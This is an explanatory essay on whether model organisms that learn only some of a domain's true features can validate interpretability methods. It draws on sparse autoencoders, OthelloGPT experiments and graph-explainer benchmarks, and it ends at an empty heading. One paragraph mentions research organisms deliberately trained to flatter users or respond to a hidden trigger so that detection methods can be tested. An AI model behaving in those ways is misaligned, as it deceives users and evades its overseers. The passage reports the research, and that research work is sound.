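# Can a model organism that represents only some of the true features validate an interpretability method?

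## Measuring an interpretability method against known features

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network produces its output by examining its internals as well as its behaviour. Their methods take the numbers a network computes between input and output and describe what those numbers encode. These descriptions are hard to check because, for most networks, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Researchers therefore often test a method on a small, well-understood network, called a model organism, and compare the method's results with a list of features they believe the network encodes. But the network may never have learned some of those features, in which case even a perfect method would score poorly for not finding them.

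### Features, directions and superposition

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called activations, which form a vector with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input that the network may encode in those activations. For example, "there is a knight on f3" is a feature of a chess position.

Researchers often use the word "feature" more loosely than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions: any function of the input, any property of the input that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third definition in mind but warned against settling on one too early. Other researchers define features as parts of the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons,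 directions in activation space, entries in a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit as things called features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. If a feature is by definition something inside the model, then "a feature that the model does not represent" is a contradiction. Using the word only for properties of the input lets us ask whether a particular model encodes them.

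Most methods assume that a model encodes a feature as a direction. Under this assumption, the activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by that feature's strength. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite a fair number of counterexamples.

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a model stores more than *d* features by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in several others. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that only a few of them are active on any one input.

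Elhage and colleagues studied very small networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs of opposite directions, and dropped the least important. At 90% it stored all five, spread out as a pentagon. The pentagon is an example of superposition, and the networks that dropped features are examples of an incomplete organism, a model that represents only some of what is true of its inputs. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every feature the same importance and still describes a regime in which directions overlap and the network drops some features.

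Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can have other causes.

### Probes, autoencoders and the missing answer key

A linear probe is the simplest way to look for a feature. A researcher has to think of the feature first, then label a set of inputs by whether it is present and train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations.

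A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activation vector *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Those directions are the columns of a matrix *D*, usually far more numerous than the dimensions of *h*, and an encoder computes the vector *z* of coefficients that says how much of each column to use. Training minimises

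$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Researchers usually hold the columns of *D* at unit length, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink its coefficients and lengthen its columns to match, lowering the penalty without becoming any sparser. Someone (or some automated pipeline) then looks at the inputs that switch each column on and gives the column a name.

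This objective rewards economical reconstruction and makes no reference to the true features. The hope is that the economical description is also the true one, and sometimes it is. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI-safety company Conjecture, describes an autoencoder that recovered the known directions used to build artificial activations. It also reports low reconstruction error alongside poor recovery when λ was too small. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders of exactly the right size and sparsity on activations built from 3,200 known feature vectors in 100 dimensions. Three SAE variants explained 67 to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features, while a fourth recovered nearly all of them in one of the settings. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence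 of recovery, so researchers have to check recovery directly against the known features.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a large language model. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) write in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* that it is hard to say beforehand which features underlie what the model does. The model's text covers nearly everything people write about, so a list would have no natural end. Some features might also have no human name. Elhage and colleagues imagine the protein-folding system AlphaFold relying on a chemical structure that chemists do not yet understand, and they would want to count that structure as a feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) takes the strict view that the true quality of a sparse autoencoder can be computed only on synthetic models, where the experimenter has chosen the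 feature directions.

Board games are an intermediate case. Karvonen and colleagues worked with networks that had learned chess and Othello from move transcripts alone. For any chess position, a short program can answer all 768 yes-or-no questions of the form "is there a white knight on this square?" (twelve kinds of piece, 64 squares). The researchers also used their own knowledge of the game to add strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned, and they acknowledge that their list may leave out important properties.

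### What a model organism is for

Biologists study fruit flies and mice largely because other biologists already have, so new findings can build on earlier ones. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) drew this comparison and asked which network should play the same role in interpretability. It proposed that the models should be open and come in several sizes, small enough for most researchers to handle and large enough to learn something interesting. They should include copies trained from different random seeds, so that claims can rest on more than one network, along with saved checkpoints and a record of the training data, so that others can replicate the training. The choice also involves a tradeoff between ease of interpretation and typicality, since a network designed to be easy to interpret may teach researchers little about the networks people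 use.

None of these criteria requires anyone to know the right answer. The same overview separately advises testing methods on simpler models, including networks compiled from a known program, because it is easier to tell whether a finding about them is true. Later usage has combined the two ideas, so "model organism" now often means a network for which the right answer is known. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025), a broad review of the field, treats model organisms as an aid to validating hypotheses about a network, alongside benchmarks that validate the methods themselves.

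Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, use "model organism" in another current sense, to mean a model that researchers have trained to show a chosen behaviour, such as flattering the user or responding to a hidden trigger, so that they can test whether interpretability methods work on it. The known fact about such a model is the one behaviour they planted, so there is no list of known features to check a method against. Wang and colleagues argue that, besides showing the behaviour, the organism should keep its general capabilities and its outputs and activations should stay natural, because the way it is trained affects which conclusions it can support.

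### Tan's proposal

Tan, in *MATS 6.0 Lee Sharkey application*, proposed building an answer-key model organism. The document is an unpublished application to MATS, a mentorship programme for AI-safety researchers. It is undated but cites work from the spring of 2024. It reports no experiments, so its claims have to be judged by its arguments and by what other people have since measured.

Tan wanted a more realistic test case for superposition than those available. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues seemed too unlike real language models, a judgement Tan took from a progress report by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Tracr compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The resulting network has known contents but, by design, no superposition, and attempts to add some artificially had not gone well.

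The proposal has four requirements. The domain must be tractable, so that someone can work out analytically which features are present in an input and help predict the output. Only a few of these features can be active at once, or superposition will not emerge. The domain must also be complex enough that a model can generalise perfectly only by learning the true features, which rules out anything a network could memorise. The model must be general enough to solve any task in the domain, whereas each Tracr network performs just one.

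These demands conflict. The easier a domain is to read off, the less likely it is to be complex, and some of the most readable domains are not sparse enough. In Tan's own case study, Othello, researchers had found 192 board features in a network trained on the game, one for each possible state (empty, mine or the opponent's) of each of the 64 squares. Every square is always in one of those states, so 64 of the 192 features hold at any point in a game. Tan suspected that this was not sparse enough to produce superposition. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) partly supports this suspicion. Learned dictionary features were far denser in an Othello network than in language models, and they fired more often as the game went on, although imperfect training of the dictionaries may account for part of the gap.

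Tan suggests restricted language tasks, programming languages and games as candidate domains, and gives a first guess at the true features of each. For code, these are the names and values of variables and the definitions of functions. For chess, they are the pieces, their positions and the rules for how they move. Tan expects these guesses to be "probably wrong" and proposes a loop to improve them.

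1. Write down candidate features, mostly from knowledge of the domain.
2. Train a sufficiently good model on the domain. This model becomes the organism, and one round of training may be enough.
3. Filter the candidates down to those that the model represents, using linear probes, for instance, or attribution patching, which estimates how far the output would shift if one swapped part of the activations.

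Tan adds a separate test of whether the organism generalises to new cases by rule. Once the organism is ready, the researcher runs an interpretability method on it, compares the recovered features with the true ones, and computes an error.

Even after the filter in step 3, Tan allows that a mismatch at the comparison stage may come from an incomplete organism as well as from a failed method. Tan concludes that absolute error is unusable but relative error can still rank methods. If the filter worked perfectly, the model would represent every feature left on the list, and every feature the method missed would be the method's error.

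### Three sets of features

T is the set of listed features, M is the set that the model organism represents, and R is the set that the method recovers. At 80% sparsity, the five-feature network from earlier has five features in T and four in M. If a method recovered exactly those four, its recall (the share of a given set that it finds) would be four out of four against M and four out of five against T. At 90% sparsity, the network represents all five features, so M equals T. A worse method that missed one of them would also score four out of five against T.

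So a flawless method and a flawed one both score 80%. In a network this small, anyone can tell the two cases apart by reading the weights, but in a chess model nobody can see M directly. If M lacks part of T, what does comparing R with T show?

A recovered feature can match a listed one partially, so comparing the two sets takes more than counting members. Tan doesn't specify the error term, but earlier work has measured partial matches. Conjecture took each true direction in the artificial data, found the learned direction at the smallest angle to it, and averaged the cosines of those angles. This requires knowing the true directions, whereas the coverage score of Karvonen and colleagues needs only labels. It treats every SAE feature as a yes-or-no detector, finds the best detector for each listed property, and averages their F1 scores (F1 combines how often a detector is right when it fires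 with how many of the true cases it catches). For an incomplete organism, both measures average over all of T, including the features the organism never learned.

The sets also don't have to be subsets of one another. M may contain features that nobody thought to list, and R may contain artefacts that are in neither T nor M.

When we validate a method, the modest claim is that it reports the features a model encodes. An organism that represents forty of a hundred listed features can support this claim if someone has established which forty. Tan replies to the worry about incomplete lists that a subset of important features might be enough for a good organism, and that seems right for the modest claim.

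Completeness is the stronger claim that the method finds every feature in the model. It requires R to cover all of M, including features nobody has listed, so even a perfect score against T would not establish it. Some safety arguments need completeness. Conjecture describes a hope among researchers at Anthropic for "enumerative safety", which would mean going through all the features of a network and stating that none violates some rule. A method that misses one feature in a hundred may be a very good detector, but it cannot support that statement, because the missed feature could violate the rule.

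## Why recovered and true features can differ

Tan gives two explanations for a mismatch. The organism may be incomplete, meaning M lacks part of T, or the method may have failed, meaning R lacks part of M.

The organism may fail to represent some true features, and the method may miss some that the organism does represent. Suppose the list has ten true features, the organism represents eight of them, and the method recovers six of those eight. Four features are missing from the result, two for each reason. The method's recall is 60% against the list and 75% against what the organism represents, but a researcher who can see only the list and the result can't tell which of the four the method missed.

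### What a mismatch refutes

Anyone who expects a method to find every listed feature is relying on two assumptions together:

$$T \subseteq M \ \text{ and } \ M \subseteq R \ \Rightarrow \ T \subseteq R$$

The method will recover every true feature if the organism represents all of them and the method recovers everything the organism represents. If the method misses a true feature, at least one of these assumptions is false, but we can't tell which from the miss alone. Repeating the comparison on more inputs doesn't help, because every repetition relies on the same two assumptions. To find out which is false, a researcher needs evidence about the organism that doesn't come from the method being tested.

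The assumption that M contains all of T can fail in two ways. The network may never have learned some fact about the domain, or it may have learned the fact in different terms from the ones the researchers wrote down. Tan's two explanations don't cover the second possibility, although the proposal does warn that first guesses at the true features will probably be wrong. In set notation, both failures look the same, with part of T missing from M. Longer training may fix the first but not the second, because there the error is in the researchers' list.

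The scoring rule adds another assumption, about when a recovered feature counts as the listed one. A badly chosen rule can score a correct recovery as a miss or an incorrect one as a hit.

### A fault in the method alone

Tan gives an example of pure method failure and credits it to Jake Mendel. There are two binary features, X and Y, and the data contain only the combinations (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). A sparse autoencoder might learn one unit for each combination. It would then reconstruct every input perfectly, but its units would represent whole data points, and Tan counts neither X nor Y as recovered. The example stipulates the true features and what the data contain, so the failure can only come from the method.

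As stated, the example is weaker than it looks. X and Y never occur together in these data, so the unit for (1,0) is on exactly when X is on, and the unit for (0,1) is on exactly when Y is on. The units would differ from X and Y only on the input (1,1), where both occur.

The failure occurs when (1,1) is added to the data. Suppose a network encodes X and Y as perpendicular directions *a* and *b* of unit length, so its activation vector is X*a* + Y*b*. A dictionary with only the columns *a* and *b* can reconstruct all four inputs, but it needs both columns for (1,1), with coefficients that add up to 2. A third column of unit length halfway between them, (*a* + *b*)/√2, can reconstruct (1,1) on its own with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs perfectly, but the larger one has a lower sparsity penalty, so the training objective favours it.

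In that dictionary the column *a* is active only on (1,0), so it detects "X without Y". If the four inputs are equally common, *a* is right every time it fires but catches only half the cases of X. This gives it an F1 score of 2/3, and no other column does better. A label-based measure such as the coverage score of Karvonen and colleagues would therefore show imperfect recovery. Conjecture's measure, which compares each true direction with the closest learned one, would show perfect recovery because *a* and *b* are both still in the dictionary.

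### A fault in the list

A well-known case of a wrong list of features comes from OthelloGPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves from transcripts of Othello games. In Othello, players place black and white pieces on a 64-square board and flip the opposing pieces they trap. The network never saw a board, so the researchers wanted to know whether it tracked one internally.

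Researchers first looked for features of the form "this square holds a black piece", "a white piece" or "nothing". Linear probes for these features got 20% or more of the squares wrong. Probes with an extra nonlinear step could reconstruct the board, so the information was in the activations, but apparently not as simple directions. Neel Nanda then showed that a linear probe could read the board if its labels depended on whose turn it was (recounted in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025). The network predicts moves for both sides, and it encodes a square as "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's. Later linear probes for these features had error rates as low as 0.5%.

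The choice of words mattered because a piece's colour depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is. For an occupied square, let *s* be +1 if the piece belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The colour of the piece is the product *st*, with +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of *s* and *t* has the same sign as their product in all four cases. A network can therefore store *s* and *t* as clean directions, which together determine the colour, while a linear probe for "black" still fails. A nonlinear probe can compute the product.

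If a researcher had benchmarked an interpretability method on this network using the original list of 192 features (black, white and empty for each square), a flawless method would have recovered the 64 "empty" features, which the network also used, and missed the other 128. The researcher would have concluded either that the network represented the board incompletely or that the method had failed. Both conclusions would have been wrong, because the network represented the whole board and the method had found the features it used.

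### Nine features out of 180

Tan cites Robert Huben's 2024 report as evidence that sparse autoencoders miss OthelloGPT's board features. The report is a good case for diagnosing why, because Huben checked the model organism before judging the method and used the corrected labels for board squares (empty, own piece and enemy piece).

Huben trained a new OthelloGPT with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. It predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original network. Huben attributed the difference to a shorter training run on fewer games. With that error rate, the network could easily have learned an incomplete representation of the board, which is a plausible explanation for any features the method failed to find.

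Huben then trained linear probes on the activations of layer 6, one for each square. They misclassified 10% of the squares, which is much worse than the best published probes but far better than chance. To compare the probes with the autoencoder, Huben scored both by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher value to a random input that has the feature than to a random input that lacks it. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With an AUROC threshold of 0.9, the probes found 180 of the 192 features. The 12 they missed were all for the four central squares, which hold pieces when the game begins.

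The sparse autoencoder used activations from the same layer and had 1,024 columns, twice the number of activation dimensions. At the same threshold, it found nine of the 180 features, and all nine detected whether a square was empty. The best detector for the owner of a piece reached only 0.86, and it was for a corner. These are the easy cases, because a square outside the centre is empty unless its move appears in the transcript, and a piece in a corner can't be flipped. Ten training runs with different random seeds repeatedly found features in the same places, around the centre and in the corners.

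After suggestions from readers, Huben tried earlier layers and untied weights, and the number of features found rose to 33. Untying lets the encoder learn its own weights instead of reusing the dictionary's columns, as it had to in the first autoencoder. The layer seems to have mattered more, since an autoencoder on layer 3 found up to 30 features and Huben described the gain from untying as small.

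Counting recovered features against 180 instead of 192 already corrects for the incomplete organism, at least for the features on this list. For each of the 171 features that the first autoencoder missed, the probes had found a direction in the same activations that detected it well, but no single autoencoder column matched it. A successful probe shows that a feature can be read linearly from the activations, but not that the network uses it. The correction is tiny here, since nine features are 4.7% of 192 and 5% of 180, but it would grow with an organism that represented fewer of the true features.

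The revised figure, 33 out of 180 (18%), is harder to interpret. The 180 came from probes on layer 6, but the better autoencoders use earlier layers, where Du and colleagues found that probes are less accurate. If fewer than 180 features pass the threshold at layer 3, the autoencoder's recall there is higher than 18%.

Huben's organism was weak, and a feature that is hard for a probe to read may be even harder for an autoencoder to isolate. In a reply to the report, however, a group in Nanda's stream of the MATS programme described extremely similar results from autoencoders it had trained on layer 6 of the original network, with several dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. If the results are that similar, neither the undertrained organism nor an unlucky choice of size or penalty can be the main cause. This is useful corroboration, but nobody can check it in detail because the group had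 not written up its work and gave no count. Both experiments also used layer 6, so they don't show whether the choice of layer matters.

The method is therefore the most likely source of the failure, but the fault could lie in this particular autoencoder or in autoencoders in general. One reader thought Huben's autoencoders were badly undertrained and suggested using ten or a hundred times as much data. Huben also hadn't tested how well OthelloGPT predicted moves when the autoencoder's output replaced the real activations, so it was unclear how much useful information was lost. The rise from nine to 33 shows that at least some of the first failure came from the set-up.

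### The dispute over the ontology

In a long reply to the report, Joseph Bloom objected to the list itself. "You don't get to pick the ontology," he wrote, meaning that researchers can't decide in advance which basic categories a network uses. He saw no clear reason to expect an autoencoder's features to sort positions the way the probes do, except for "this square is a legal move". On this view, "mine", "yours" and "empty" may also be the wrong list. A probe can read them from the activations, but the network may not store positions in those terms.

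Bloom also described how an autoencoder could miss a feature even if the network did represent it. The sparsity penalty favours separate units for "A with B" and "A without B" over one unit for A, as in the four-point version of the X and Y example. He proposed testing for this by training a probe on a handful of autoencoder features at once. If the probe can predict what is on a square, the autoencoder has split the feature into pieces; otherwise, it has lost the feature. Huben agreed that someone should run the test.

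One of Huben's findings fits the idea of split features. A column that was useless as a detector for any single square fired when F2 to F6, five squares in a line, were all white, and fired more weakly when the neighbouring line, E2 to E6, was all white. Another reader suggested that if long runs of one colour are common in the games, an autoencoder may do better to store a whole run than to build it from separate squares. In that case, using different games might change the result more than better training would.

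Huben agreed that people can't choose the ontology, but replied that this made the result interesting. A network might contain both an ontology that people understand and an alien one. An autoencoder could then return many interpretable features and still miss the ones people had asked about. Huben worried that the same could happen with a far more capable system.

Bloom and Huben were testing different claims. Bloom is right that the 180 features can't test whether an autoencoder returns the units a network computes with until someone shows that single squares are such units. Huben was testing whether an autoencoder will recover a known, readable feature, and for that claim 180 is a fair denominator and the result was poor. Anyone who hopes to use the method to check for a particular dangerous feature needs the claim Huben was testing to be true.

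Some evidence suggests that OthelloGPT itself uses features for the board squares. A researcher who had run causal tests on the network said that it uses these features mostly in the middle layers, even though probes read them more accurately in later layers. Near the end of the network, the legality of moves is what matters, and the contents of each square may matter less. That would explain why autoencoders did better on earlier layers, and suggests that layer 6 was a poor place to look for these features.

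### Later autoencoders on Othello

Later work on Othello networks hasn't settled how many of the 180 features an autoencoder can recover. Du and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of an eight-layer OthelloGPT, with ten random seeds. For each seed, they took the 50 features that best classified the contents of a square, kept those with an AUROC above 0.7, and counted how often each square appeared. Corners and edges dominated in layer 1, and central squares became more prominent in layers 2 and 4. They concluded that autoencoders show what each layer has learned more clearly than probes do. But their threshold is much looser than Huben's 0.9, and a tally of the best features gives little information about the ones the autoencoders missed, so the results can't be compared with the counts of nine and 33.

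Du and colleagues also looked for stability, a property that earlier lists had left out. A piece is stable if nobody can flip it for the rest of the game. They found features that predicted stability, mostly in layers 2 to 4. The features varied between seeds, and the researchers acknowledge that they may instead detect simpler things that go with stability, such as certain arrangements of edge and corner pieces. An autoencoder feature that matches a property newly added to the list may therefore still represent a different property.

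*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a UCLA thesis, measures how many of the autoencoder's features a list of known features can explain, rather than how many listed features the autoencoder finds. The model organism is a transformer that predicts legal moves on a smaller, 36-square board with 99.62% accuracy. For each autoencoder feature, the thesis fits a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about hand-written properties of the position, and checks how well the tree predicts when the feature fires. Because a tree can combine several squares, it can describe a feature like "these five squares are all white", which would count as a failure in a test that matches each feature to one square.

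The share of autoencoder features that a tree predicts almost perfectly, with an F1 above 0.99, falls from 35.8% in the first layer to 6.8% in the last. To find out why, the thesis compares single trees with random forests, which pool many trees and can capture more complicated rules. It concludes that the main obstacle is the list of hand-written properties, which contains no adequate description for 13 to 20% of the features. The autoencoders also preserved nearly all of the network's accuracy, something Huben's first experiment didn't check. These results don't measure how many individual squares the autoencoders recovered, but they show that a list can be inadequate even where a program can compute every fact about the position.

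### The same problem in graph networks

Researchers who evaluate explanations of graph networks ran into this ambiguity several years before Tan's proposal. A graph network takes nodes and connections as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and an explainer marks the parts of the input that led to a given prediction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the usual test. Researchers generate random graphs, plant a small pattern in each that determines the correct answer, train a network on them, and score the explainer by whether it finds the pattern. The planted pattern corresponds to the list. The explainer reports parts of one input rather than features of the activations, but the comparison is ambiguous in the same way, because the network may have solved the task without using the planted pattern.

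Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raised this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) summarises it as the concern that the patterns in the data may not match what the network relies on. *DT+GNN* (2022) gives an example, using a graph network built from decision trees so that people can read its rules. The task was to tell graphs that contain a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) from graphs that contain a cycle. The network learned to recognise houses and labelled everything else a cycle, so no part of the graph serves as evidence for the "cycle" label. The benchmark therefore counts an explainer as wrong for not highlighting the cycle, even though the explainer has described the network correctly.

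Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found the problem in standard test sets. They trained three kinds of graph network on four tasks with planted patterns, and every network reached perfect accuracy. But two of the explainers did poorly on one kind, a recursive network that applies the same step repeatedly. On three of the tasks, their explanations had AUROC scores between 0.70 and 0.81 against the planted patterns, while random explanations score about 0.5.

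Fontanesi and colleagues then noticed that a network could classify every graph in the house-or-cycle task without detecting either shape, by using the average number of connections per node. A house has six connections and a five-node cycle has five, so the average is 2.08 in graphs with a house and exactly 2 in graphs with a cycle. The other two tasks allow the same shortcut. When the researchers redefined the correct explanation as the set of well-connected nodes, the scores for the recursive network rose to between 0.99 and 1, although the explainers and networks had not changed.

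The new answer key came partly from studying the explanations, so some agreement with them is unsurprising. The gradient-based explainer also scored a perfect 1 on several networks that the researchers believe did use the planted shapes, and they suspect that it favours well-connected nodes in any network. The other explainer's scores are better evidence, because those for the two other kinds of network fell in five of six cases under the new key, as they should if those networks had learned the shapes.

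A method can also score better than it should when the features a network uses differ from those on the list. Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, trained one network on clean data and another on data in which the planted pattern tended to appear with a particular kind of background, so the second network could rely on the background instead. A good explainer should give different results for the two networks. PGExplainer, a widely used method, gave similar results for both, and they agreed closely with the planted pattern. A benchmark would have scored it highly even though its explanation missed the bias.

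Akhavan Rahnama (2023) described the "blame problem" in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. The problem arises when an explanation scores badly and we can't tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. The paper is about methods that assign an importance score to each input variable for a single prediction. Akhavan Rahnama believed that nobody had highlighted the problem before, although Faber and colleagues had done so for graph networks. In one case, the designers of a synthetic dataset had declared one variable irrelevant to a cluster of points, but the trained network's nearest decision boundary lay along that variable. An explanation that marked the variable as important would have been right about the network but received a lower score.

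Akhavan Rahnama prefers to test explainers on models simple enough to read, so that the correct importance scores come from the model instead of the data. In logistic regression, for example, each variable contributes its weight times its value to the log-odds of the prediction. If an explainer's scores don't match these contributions, the error is in the explainer. However, people want explainers for models they can't read, and an explainer that succeeds on a readable model may not succeed on those.

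Another response is to keep the complicated network and test whether it needs the planted pattern. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) removes the connections that an explanation marks as important, trains the network a little further on the reduced graphs, and measures its accuracy. The same procedure can be applied to the planted pattern. The extra training is meant to familiarize the network with graphs that have pieces missing, since their unfamiliarity alone could cause errors. But Akhavan Rahnama objected to earlier tests that relied on retraining because the retrained network may no longer represent the one under study, and that objection applies here too. If accuracy stays high without the pattern, the original network may have ignored the pattern, or the further training may have taught it to use something else.

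## How to find out which features a model represents

To tell whether a method missed a feature or the organism never represented it, we need to know M, the set of features the organism represents. M depends on how we define "represents".

### Five ways a feature can be missing

A chess piece is pinned if moving it would expose the king behind it. A network that predicts chess moves can lack the feature "one of my pieces is pinned" in several senses.

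The model may hold no information about pins, as when the smallest networks in the superposition experiments gave a feature no direction. This is probably rare in a transformer that reads whole chess games, because its activations across the transcript usually determine which moves the players made, and a chess program can work out every pin from the moves. If researchers could use unlimited computation to read the activations, nearly every fact about the board would count as represented. They therefore restrict themselves to simple methods such as linear probes, and most of the other cases come from that restriction.

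The network may encode pins non-linearly, so that a linear probe fails where a more flexible one succeeds, as happened with black and white pieces in Othello. It may encode them so weakly, or with so much interference, that a probe is right only some of the time. Or it may encode them at a different layer or point in the transcript from the one the probe reads. Karvonen and colleagues read chess positions only at the full stop before each of White's moves, because some other characters carry little information about the board, and the position is unclear halfway through a move like "Nf3".

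A probe may also read a feature that the network never uses. *Are the features learned by the model the same*, a post about sparse autoencoders, gives a hypothetical example. Suppose a language model is trained on a large text collection that excludes Wikipedia, and an autoencoder is then trained on the model's activations for text that includes it. The autoencoder may well learn a column for Wikipedia's citation format, because such a column helps compress those activations. But the format was absent from the model's training data, and the model has no dedicated direction for it. The post classifies this as a feature of the dataset and states a preference for features that someone could recognise from the model's weights.

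These distinctions change the size of M. Karvonen and colleagues trained linear probes on layer 6 of ChessGPT, a transformer that had learned chess from transcripts, for 15 properties or groups of properties. The probes reached an F1 score of at least 0.95 on nine of them, at least 0.9 on eleven and at least 0.65 on all 15. If we count a property as recovered when the best autoencoder column for it has an F1 of at least 0.8, seven of the 15 are recovered. For the same autoencoders, recall is then 47% against the whole list, 64% against an M of eleven and 78% against an M of nine. If we also required that editing a feature change the network's moves, M might shrink again.

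### What good predictions show

Tan proposes a behavioural test. A network that represents the true features should generalise perfectly to new cases, and do so by following the rules of the domain rather than by looking up the most similar case it has memorised. If that is right, a network that generalises badly doesn't represent all the true features. A network might still generalise well without representing them, so Tan requires a domain too complex for that to be possible.

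Even the first half of this is too strong, because a network can encode the board correctly and still make mistakes about which moves are legal. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured how much probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves over 1,000 games. The share is low but grows during a game, reaching 7.1% at move 58, although probes can read the board from the same network. A literal reading of Tan's test would rule out OthelloGPT, which the proposal presents as a case where researchers found the true features.

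Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) study the inference from good predictions to the true features in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They treat a domain as a finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for which moves are possible in each state and where they lead. In Othello, a state is a board plus whose turn it is. A network recovers the automaton if, after every legal sequence of moves, it allows exactly the legal continuations, where "allows" means giving them more than a negligible probability. They prove that a network does this if and only if it always allows every legal next move and no others. So the inference holds for a perfect predictor, at least as far as its outputs go.

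Predictions that are only nearly perfect don't show that a model represents the true state. Vafa and colleagues give an example using a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for *n* discs, until the grid is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if its column has room. A model with no information about the board could give every column a probability of 1/7. It can go wrong only when some column is full, so with *n* = 1000 it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

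Blind guessing would fail much sooner in Othello, where many empty squares are illegal moves at any moment. Still, the example shows that a model with a 99.8% legal-move rate does not necessarily represent 99.8% of the board.

A perfect predictor may also lack the features on a researcher's list. At each turn of cumulative Connect-4, it needs to determine only which of the seven columns are full. A transformer can work this out afresh before every move by re-reading the whole transcript. Somewhere it has to compare each column's count with the limit, but it doesn't have to represent "column 3 holds exactly 412 discs" as a separate, readable feature. A researcher who listed every such count would have about 7,000 features and might find hardly any of them in a flawless player. Researchers also can't tell from behaviour which of two equivalent encodings a model uses, such as "black" and "white"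 or "mine" and "yours". At best, behaviour shows that the network tracks the state, but not which features it uses to do so.

Vafa and colleagues propose two sharper behavioural tests. For a pair of different states, they find the shortest continuations that are legal from one but not the other, and check whether the network also allows them from only that one. For a pair of transcripts that lead to the same state, they check whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The blind guesser in Connect-4 allows every continuation after every transcript, so it identifies none of the distinguishing continuations and its recall on the first test is zero.

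They tried the tests on transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. The next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and the activations appeared to encode the taxi's location. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the transformers' outputs, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The transformers also failed at route planning when the researchers introduced detours.

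According to Cao and colleagues' summary, an Othello network trained on random legal games treated the same board as the same state regardless of the moves that led to it, but one trained on championship games did not. The second network would predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. ChessGPT also learned from human games, so we should be more suspicious of its good legal-move rate than of the usual OthelloGPT's.

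A follow-up by some of the same researchers asks what a network falls back on when it has to learn something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give every state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a small sample of labelled transcripts, and look at its predictions for other transcripts. They repeat this with many sets of labels. If $\phi(X)$ is the state that transcript $X$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(X)$ is the label the network predicts after fine-tuning on the sample $D$, the two scores are

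$$\Pr\big[\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\,\big|\,\phi(X_i)=\phi(X_j)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\big[\hat m_D(X_i)\neq\hat m_D(X_j)\,\big|\,\phi(X_i)\neq\phi(X_j)\big].$$

The first score is high if the network treats transcripts with the same state alike, and the second is high if it distinguishes transcripts with different states. Both are needed because a network that always predicts 1 would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The scores depend only on whether transcripts have the same state, so they are the same whether researchers describe the board by colour or by owner.

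In Othello, the networks were biased towards the set of legal next moves and only weakly towards the board. A version of the test for planetary orbits had a similar result. A transformer predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that varied between subsets of the data.

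M could still represent the board despite this result. Fine-tuning measures which of a network's features are easiest to build on, and a network could represent the board in its middle layers while a new task draws on the legality of moves, which matters most near the output. But the result is evidence that good play alone doesn't show which features produce it.

### What a probe shows

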